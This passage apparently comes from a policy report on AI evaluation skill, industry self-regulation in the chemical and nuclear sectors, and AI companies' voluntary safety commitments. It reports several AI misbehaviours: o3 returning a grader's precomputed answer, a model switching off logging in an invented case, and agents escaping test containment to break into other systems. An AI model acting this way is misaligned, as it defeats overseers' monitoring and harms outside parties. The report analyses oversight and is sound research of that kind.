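The Soviet Union came close to testing whether a description is enough to build an atomic bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, and its scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain took five years to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

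These durations overstate the difficulty of design, because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material. The designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems, but point out that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge important. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, most of them with little personal help from an earlier programme. A lack of tacit knowledge therefore slowed these countries down without stopping them. A written description helped them avoid some mistakes, but they still had to repeat much of the experimental work.

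### How test set-up changes a result

AI evaluators need this sort of practical skill most obviously in elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Much of the result depends on the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

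In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, players have to work out the rules and goals of puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, did surprisingly badly on it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's puzzled staff turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

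Later models did much better, but the test set-up still affected their scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the next model, one from a standard harness that lets a model carry forward its own notes and one from an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent, but "only with a special test setup" (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up.

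| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the model or built by an outside team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |

GPT-6 Astra's adapted run also cost less than its standard run (about $19,000, compared with about $26,000), so a larger budget does not explain the difference.

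A standard set-up suits ARC Prize, which wants to compare models fairly. But a safety evaluator usually needs to know what a capable and determined user could get a model to do, and a standard set-up can be misleading about that. Suppose a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 90 per cent on a test of hacking skill. If scores in the two set-ups differed as much as they did for GPT-6 Astra, the same model would fall well below the threshold in one and far above it in the other.

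Once OpenAI had found the two settings, anybody with access could turn them on. Doubting the original score was harder. A low capability score, like a low reading from sapphire, may reflect the tester's skill as much as the thing being tested. Evaluators therefore need some of Chekhov's patience, especially when a low score would let everybody stop testing.

### Judging what a result means

The comparison with sapphire does not hold for high scores, which can easily be false in AI testing. In June 2025 METR described several models that had cheated on its tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it found the answer the grading software had already worked out and returned that. Anyone who looked only at the score would have credited the model with a skill it had not shown, so somebody had to read the transcript and recognise what had happened.

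The evaluators in the invented case face the same kind of question about their two unexplained runs, which could indicate a real danger or be an artefact of the test. Weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory made similar judgements when production plants reported scratched or nicked parts. In the late 1980s they judged 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Testing or discarding every marked part would have cost too much, so someone with experience had to decide which marks mattered.

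Statistics can help the evaluators with part of their problem. Two unexplained runs out of 200 is a rate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 3.6 per cent. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a fresh batch of 50 runs will contain none about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6), so a clean rerun of that size should not reassure the team. They would need about 300 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

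People can learn these calculations from a textbook, but they need judgement to decide whether 300 more runs of the same programming job would resemble the work customers will give the model. The resemblance matters more if the strange behaviour appears only in certain kinds of task.

Choosing what to probe is harder still, since an evaluator can't calculate an interval for a danger that nobody thought to test for. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) describes a healthcare model that used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers were already worried about bias and looking for it, so an instruction to check for it would not have helped much. They needed somebody who knew enough about American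 healthcare to suspect the cost data.

### How evaluators acquire these skills

Working beside an experienced evaluator is the most direct way to learn, whether in a first job or through one of the fellowships described earlier. People also carry skills with them when they change employers. Collins mapped twelve transfers of knowledge among the laser laboratories, four of which involved someone spending an extended period at another laboratory. Nearly all the others built on an earlier exchange of information or a personal acquaintance, which suggests that a newcomer without contacts would struggle to arrange even a visit.

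Joint testing gives people from different organisations a reason to look at the same results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models and published what they found. The British and American government institutes had already tested models together before release. If two teams get different scores from the same model, they have to compare set-ups, and they may discover a habit that neither had thought to mention.

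Rival companies still have reasons to withhold know-how. Among the British laser builders, the most generous source of help was a government defence laboratory, which was so far ahead of the universities that it had nothing to fear from them. A government AI institute could help in the same way, since it doesn't sell models, but it would need enough staff to handle requests. The defence laboratory became less accessible as enquiries increased, and one of the laser's Canadian inventors lost a year of development work to lectures and conferences.

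Software can pass on some of the skill without people having to meet. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a new group doesn't have to build its own. A good tool can also greatly improve a model's results. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a team outside the model's developer used its own open-source harness to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent.

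This evidence supports the value of tools more than the weapons programmes do. Iraq bought much of the specialised equipment and software it needed before 1991, but its programme still lacked enough skilled people. The difference may be that a puzzle game has a clear score, so a team can keep adjusting its harness until the score rises, whereas an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is hiding its intentions has no such score.

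### Does the expertise sit inside the companies?

Companies train the models, see them months before anyone else and can afford staff to study them. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier systems gathers where people build them "and nowhere else". They add that the gap between companies and outside bodies widens every year. If they are right, only the companies' own staff can properly judge the companies' work.

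The claim is strongest for knowledge of a particular model. OpenAI's staff know what went into GPT-6 Astra's training and which settings suit it. The model's adapter preserved a form of reasoning that outsiders can't read, so ARC Prize could use that reasoning to get a better score but couldn't examine it. Outside testers who receive a model shortly before its release may spend much of their time learning what its developers already know.

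Other evidence suggests that people can learn some of these skills without training a frontier model. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The weaknesses looked useless at first because the product had other protections, but the government's testers combined them with an attack on the AI model itself and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem after the testers reported it. The testers' skills came from conventional computer security.

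MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same pattern in nuclear weapons work, where engineers could draw on experience with civilian power stations and the study of explosives. AI evaluators can likewise draw on biology, security, statistics and experimental psychology. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested models from several companies, while each company's staff mostly know their own models.

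The companies' expertise also has limits, and even a developer can misjudge what it takes to test a model safely. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another organisation's systems.

A weaker, more defensible claim is that companies know most about a new model's peculiarities around the time they have to decide whether to release it. Barkett and colleagues themselves recommend independent evaluators whose access doesn't depend on the developer, and these would be of little use if outsiders could never become competent. But outside evaluators need regular practice to stay competent. Weapons designers feared that their judgement would fade without nuclear tests, and an evaluator who sees only one new model a year would probably have the same problem. Access to companies therefore affects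 how skilled auditors become, as well as what they can find in a particular audit.

### Reports, exams and checklists

Evaluators have tried to write down more of what they do. In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and included a three-page template in the paper. A report that follows STREAM explains how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers drew out the model's ability and scored its answers, how people performed for comparison, and what the company concluded.

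A reader of such a report can spot a missing comparison or a weak set-up, but can't tell whether better testers would have found a stronger one, because the standard mainly covers the tests that a company chose to report. Collins wanted experimenters in physics to state how long a result took to achieve the first time, how many attempts failed, and how hard it still was to achieve. This would be easy to do and would suit AI as well. An evaluation team could write that it tried fourteen set-ups over three weeks and that the last four barely changed the score. A reader would then have some idea whether the team had stopped too early.

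Kroll and colleagues count documentation in general, along with audits that focus on models, among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because people carry them out without considering how they lead to safety. The criticism is fair when a company offers a completed template as proof that its model is safe. It is weaker when the template records failed attempts and doubtful choices, because critics can then challenge them.

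A written exam can't show whether a candidate will distrust a convenient result. A practical exam would do better, for example one in which the candidate gets 200 transcripts with a faulty permission setting hidden among them and has to explain the strange runs. But the examiner could plant only faults that evaluators already understand, and the content would go out of date quickly. An exam written in June 2026 would probably not have covered whether the harness kept the model's reasoning, yet by August any competent evaluator should have known to check. Supervised work on live models, with a senior colleague reviewing the results, would test more of the skill but cost far more.

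Checklists are most useful for mistakes that somebody has already made. Kroll and colleagues quote a saying from aviation that checklists "are written in blood", because an item is often added only after a disaster. AI evaluators have learned from less serious mistakes, and they can now add "Does the harness keep the model's reasoning?" to every checklist. If the team in the invented case had used a checklist that covered permission settings, it could have explained two of its four strange runs on the first morning and spent the rest of the two days on the others.

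## What self-regulation achieved in the chemical and nuclear industries

A checklist takes almost no money or time, but most safety work takes both, and a company may hope that others will do it. Navaie's code has this weakness. After disasters in their industries, American chemical and nuclear companies tried to overcome the problem by policing one another. The nuclear companies seem to have done much better at it.

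### The free-rider problem

Economists call this the free-rider problem, in which people or firms benefit from a shared good whether or not they help pay for it. In an invented example, six equal firms make the same dangerous product. An accident at one firm turns customers and governments against all six, costing each firm 100 and the industry 600. A safety programme costs a firm 10 and cuts its own accident risk by five percentage points.

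When one firm adopts the programme, the industry's expected loss falls by 0.05 × 600 = 30, three times what the programme costs. But the firm itself gains only 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than the 10 it would pay, so it declines. If all six firms adopted the programme, each would gain 30 and pay 10, for a net gain of 20. Each would still be tempted to drop out, because it would gain 25 from the other five programmes and pay nothing.

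The firm will therefore take part only if refusal costs it more than 5, perhaps through a fine or a lost contract. More generally, it takes part when

Δ × *L* / *n* + *s* > *c*

where Δ is the cut in risk, *L* the industry's loss from an accident, *n* the number of equal firms, *s* the expected cost of refusing and *c* the cost of the programme. With two firms, each gains 15 and needs no pressure. With 160 firms, each gains less than 0.2, so refusal has to cost nearly 10. Detection matters as well. If inspectors catch only half the refusers, the penalty in the six-firm case has to exceed 10 to have an expected cost above 5.

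Firms have different reasons to join a safety programme. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, argue that a company as large as Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would join even if others did nothing. Badly run firms have an incentive to join because membership makes them look like everyone else. Economists call this adverse selection. A related danger, moral hazard, is that a firm joins and then doesn't do the work.

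### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and in industry polls only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989 as a condition of membership.

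The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote.

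King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach worked. They used the US government's register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of each size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. This let them compare a small paint factory with other small paint factories rather than with a refinery.

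Firms that joined Responsible Care in 1990 tended to be dirtier than their peers, as adverse selection would predict, and they then improved more slowly. Members' scores relative to the rest of the industry improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members' scores, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could honestly advertise a large reduction that had little to do with the program.

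The evidence that membership made firms worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They also suggested that the programme might have drawn critics' attention to non-members, which could have pushed them to clean up.

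Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected to parts of King and Lenox's analysis. King and Lenox had relied on plants' own reports of how their output changed, which were inconsistent. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80. King and Lenox's stricter test also depended on the few firms that joined or left during the study. A more serious problem was that firms chose whether to join, so members might have polluted more or less than non-members even without joining.

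To get around this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for instance, might persuade Dow to join, but would not by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. They applied the method to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of comparable plants. The final version of the study covered 3,278 plants and estimated a 15.9 per cent increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

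The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. Among 2,963 plants over the same years, their main estimate was that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but a benefit is plausible. A company needs less pressure from its peers to prevent explosions, which kill its own workers and wreck its own equipment, than to reduce pollution, much of which its neighbours breathe.

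### Adding outside certification

Critics of Responsible Care had long asked for independent checks. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and few of those answered every question. The association introduced a form of peer review in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of plants were able and willing to supply the information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) recount this history in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* and point out that the peer reviews did not look for breaches of regulations.

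The association approved compulsory third-party certification in 2002. Members had to start obtaining certificates in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007, and renew every three years. This let researchers compare the same plants before and after third-party certification began, with non-members as a control group.

Third-party certification had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. An earlier draft had pointed to a reduction, so the result may depend on the method. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the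 same years.

The result for accidents is not decisive, because the larger sample in the 2014 draft contained only 150 accidents in 21,741 plant-years, and a study with so few events could easily miss a moderate improvement. The draft also found that the programme's earlier safety gains had levelled off, perhaps because other companies had caught up, which would have left certifiers less to improve. For emissions, a likelier explanation is that certifiers checked management practices, so they could confirm that a plant had a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste barely fell.

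### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gave the first detailed account of the institute and judged it a surprising success. The title describes the utilities' position after the accident, when a mistake by any one of them could have ruined them all.

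The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how the institute worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant and one or two weeks on its report. It watched operators deal with simulated emergencies, and it avoided checklists because INPO thought they would encourage people to tick boxes. The engineers on loan also took ideas back to their employers,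 as visitors to the laser laboratories did.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them everyone's grades. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. Other executives could offer to lend staff to the struggling plant. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honour that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

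Low grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer for plant damage could see the grades and charged better plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and in practice the insurer's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing cover, but no utility ever left. INPO could also afford good inspectors, because it had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and matched industry salaries.

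The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported persistent failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. Letters, meetings and more inspections did not fix them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. In 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The case established INPO's reputation, but peer pressure had failed for years until the NRC closed the plant.

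### How much did INPO cause?

American nuclear plants improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common after the early 1980s, and the country has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that INPO "does appear to have helped".

INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate because every utility belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common when nearly all firms in an industry join a programme at the same time. The accident also led the NRC to tighten its own rules, so plants would probably have become safer even without INPO. The lack of another meltdown is also weak evidence, because it is hard to estimate from one accident how often others would have followed.

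Some of the usual evidence concerns output rather than safety. According to 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full power. The commentator Jack Devanney attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand catching up with an oversupply of power stations, though he also gives INPO much of the credit. He believes plants would get no worse if the NRC were abolished, but the Peach Bottom case suggests otherwise.

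INPO's advice often paid for itself. One of its executives told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so utilities have a financial reason to follow good advice whatever their peers think. INPO's record therefore partly reflects the sharing of profitable know-how, which makes it weaker evidence that peer pressure can make companies in other industries accept safety measures that lose them money.

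### Would the same conditions hold for frontier developers?

The free-rider example suggests five conditions that make peer enforcement easier, and the two industries differed on most of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in about 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few members** | Each bears more of the loss from an accident | About 160 of some 1,500 firms | All 26 utilities |
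| **Shared fate** | One firm's accident hurts the others | Shared reputation, but firms competed | Shared reputation and limited competition |
| **Visible performance** | Peers can detect a firm that shirks | Self-assessment | Peer inspection and grades |
| **Real sanctions** | Refusal costs more than taking part | No expulsions | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, lost jobs |
| **Regulator in reserve** | Somebody can act when peers fail | No formal link to the codes | The NRC could close a plant |

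Two cases aren't enough to show which conditions matter most, because INPO had the advantage on nearly all of them. King and Lenox suspected that penalties from well-informed outsiders were decisive. Responsible Care's later record fits that idea. It gained outside certifiers in 2005 and still showed no clear improvement, so outsiders who can only check a company's procedures may not be enough.

Frontier developers meet the first condition fairly well. A 2026 blueprint from ARI, an American advocacy group, would cover only "a handful" of companies, those that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in a year. But the number of companies could grow, and INPO is having trouble recruiting newcomers. According to Camacho, only one of the nine companies in the US government's pilot scheme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme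 for suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later. One argued that it was too early to commit to a system that INPO had built around large conventional plants.

There is some evidence that AI companies share one another's fate. An article in Lawfare describes how the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, forcing the company to disable it, and then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions, but the episode showed OpenAI that a government response to a rival could reach it within days or weeks. However, customers who lose trust in one company's model can switch to another's, so a rival's accident may bring in business. An industry whose members share only a reputation can also protect it more cheaply than by improving safety, because a trade association can try to change public opinion, as King and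 Lenox point out.

Competition across borders is a bigger obstacle. Government regulation limited competition between American utilities, and none of them could lose customers to a foreign reactor. An AI company's customers can switch to a foreign model within hours. Suppose the safety programme in the six-firm example delays a firm's product, and the firm loses customers worth 15 to a foreign rival. The programme now costs the firm 25, so it will join only if refusing costs more than 20, instead of more than 5. If the lost customers were worth 25, the programme would cost 35, which is more than the industry's gain of 30, and the six firms would reject it even if they could all bind themselves to it. People outside the industry might still want it, because the 600 leaves out any harm that the companies don't pay for.

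An agreement that included foreign developers would reduce this pressure. Nuclear operators share information and review one another's plants through a world association, but they don't compete for the same customers, and their governments don't treat a power station's safety record as a strategic secret. AI inspections may be more sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) observes that examinations of American stockbrokers have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. American and Chinese companies would each have good reason to refuse entry to an inspector from a competitor in the other country.

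Performance is also harder to measure in AI. INPO could count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation. Frontier developers have no such agreed measures, and their test scores can change several-fold depending on how the test is set up. Peer inspectors could help, because they would have the experience to judge what produced a score. In the invented case, evaluators on loan from other companies might have recognised the cause of the two unexplained runs. But they would also have seen an unreleased model a week before its launch, and their employers would want that information. Permanent inspectors who weren't returning to a competitor would be safer, though they would need to be paid nearly as much as the companies pay.

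AI developers have few ways to punish one another. A company can release a model without an insurer's approval or a good grade from its peers, and antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose. CEPA's *A High-Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum into a standards and enforcement body like the one for the American electricity grid. Such a body would need to leave lobbying to another organization. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while also lobbying for oil companies, and industry officials told the oil-spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

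The AI industry only partly has a regulator that could step in if self-regulation failed. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (2026) lists state laws in California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's code of practice, and testing by the US government before release. The restrictions on Fable 5 showed that the federal government can stop a model, but it improvised them and then backed down after informal talks. Other companies can't easily use the threat of government action to discipline a careless one, because none of them knows what would trigger it. Lawfare reports that officials have since drafted a proposal for an industry body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would make the threat more predictable.

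From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked in offshore oil and gas was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil-spill commission attributed this to differences in safety culture and regulation. Governments may be tempted to cut back their own checks once an industry body seems to be working. The NRC's chair has cited the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections, at a time when companies with no experience of running reactors are preparing to build them.

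## AI companies' voluntary commitments and whether they were kept

Frontier developers made joint commitments to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026, but they have no counterpart to INPO, which sends inspectors to nuclear plants and grades them privately. None of the commitments includes a penalty, so a company that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment, and only if the breach is noticed.

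| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signed | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Central promise | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report what they can do | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
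| Outside scrutiny | Red-teaming by outsiders | Outside evaluators "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for publishing the framework | None at signing; the first is now 31 December 2026 |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed all three. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first two but not the accord.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

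Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to make promises at the White House. Four of their eight commitments concerned security and testing: to have insiders and outsiders red-team new models, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it), and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The companies also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models can and can't do, to study the technology's risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

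These promises were easy to keep in some form. They covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, and none specified how much work a company had to do. For example, a company that hired two outsiders to attack a model for an afternoon could say it had done external red-teaming.

The commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) went further on paper. Companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to explain all this in their safety frameworks.

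Outsiders could check whether companies kept their promise to publish a framework because it had a deadline. By March 2025, twenty companies had signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. The original signatories not listed included IBM, Mistral and Samsung. xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to revise within three months. The final version appeared in August 2025, about three months late.

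### How researchers scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments of 2023 into specific criteria and searched public material for evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

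*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries. The third assessment, the AI Safety Index, comes from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a halt to the most advanced AI development. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company survey, and a panel of independent experts assigned grades based on that evidence.

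| Assessment | Companies | Scores | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Average just over half; highest 83% | Protecting model weights |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 8% to 35% | Stating how much risk is acceptable, when to pause development, and how to look for unknown risks |
| AI Safety Index | 8 | C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) to D- (Alibaba Cloud) | Plans for keeping control of very capable AI, where nobody scored above D |

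The scores measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done what it promised, and a vague promise is easy to meet. Stelling and colleagues applied stricter criteria than the companies had agreed to, so a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that a company broke 80 per cent of its promises. Their detailed findings are more damaging than the totals. The signatories at Seoul had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back any model that crossed them, yet most frameworks gave no figure for acceptable risk and no clear point at which development would stop. Some improvement would be easy. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices that already appeared in at least one of the twelve frameworks.

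All three assessments depend heavily on what companies publish. A zero for weight security means the researchers found no public evidence of it. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, especially if their security is poor. But this secrecy can't explain most of the shortfall in the White House study. If the eight commitments counted equally, leaving out weight security would raise the average only to a little under 60 per cent.

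A high score can also mislead. OpenAI had published the most about its work and came first in 2025. Less than a year later, in July 2026, its agents escaped. A rubric based on public documents could not have measured how well the company contained its models during testing, because that would have required someone to inspect the test environment.

### The accord of September 2026

That escape was one of several. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and entered other people's systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs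 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, which commits each company to four layers:

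1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
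4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the issues they raise.

The design resembles the way banks and listed companies control their finances, in that each layer checks the work of the one before it, but nearly every important term is open to interpretation. The signatories did not define "robust" controls or agree on how much power the internal team should have, such as whether it could delay a release. They also did not require anyone to publish anything. "Auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs, and a company could choose whichever it found more comfortable. An independent committee may also have limited power at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

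In the invented case, the company could comply with all four layers and still release its model on Thursday. It had a control, the logging, and a team that noticed when the model switched it off. A signed contract would satisfy the third layer even if the auditor didn't visit until spring, and the board committee could read about the two unexplained runs at its next meeting. The company itself would decide the hard question of whether extra monitoring "remediates" a problem whose cause nobody knows.

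The accord does not specify what happens if a company breaks its commitments. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced means of enforcement, and Trump described the accord as "morally binding". People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law, but a breach of the accord gives them no additional claim. For example, a class action against OpenAI over its agents' intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face relies on a Californian statute about access to computers.

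The government could put pressure on a company that ignored the accord, but it has close ties to some of the signatories. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reported.

### Arguments over the accord

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a first step that doesn't slow the industry down. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and Amodei used the same words, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the matter as more or less settled. Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the document offers a path toward a standard for self-regulation but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Trump made the practical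 argument that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

Trump's point has some merit, since much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. But it is an odd defence of an agreement whose third layer depends on outsiders gaining access.

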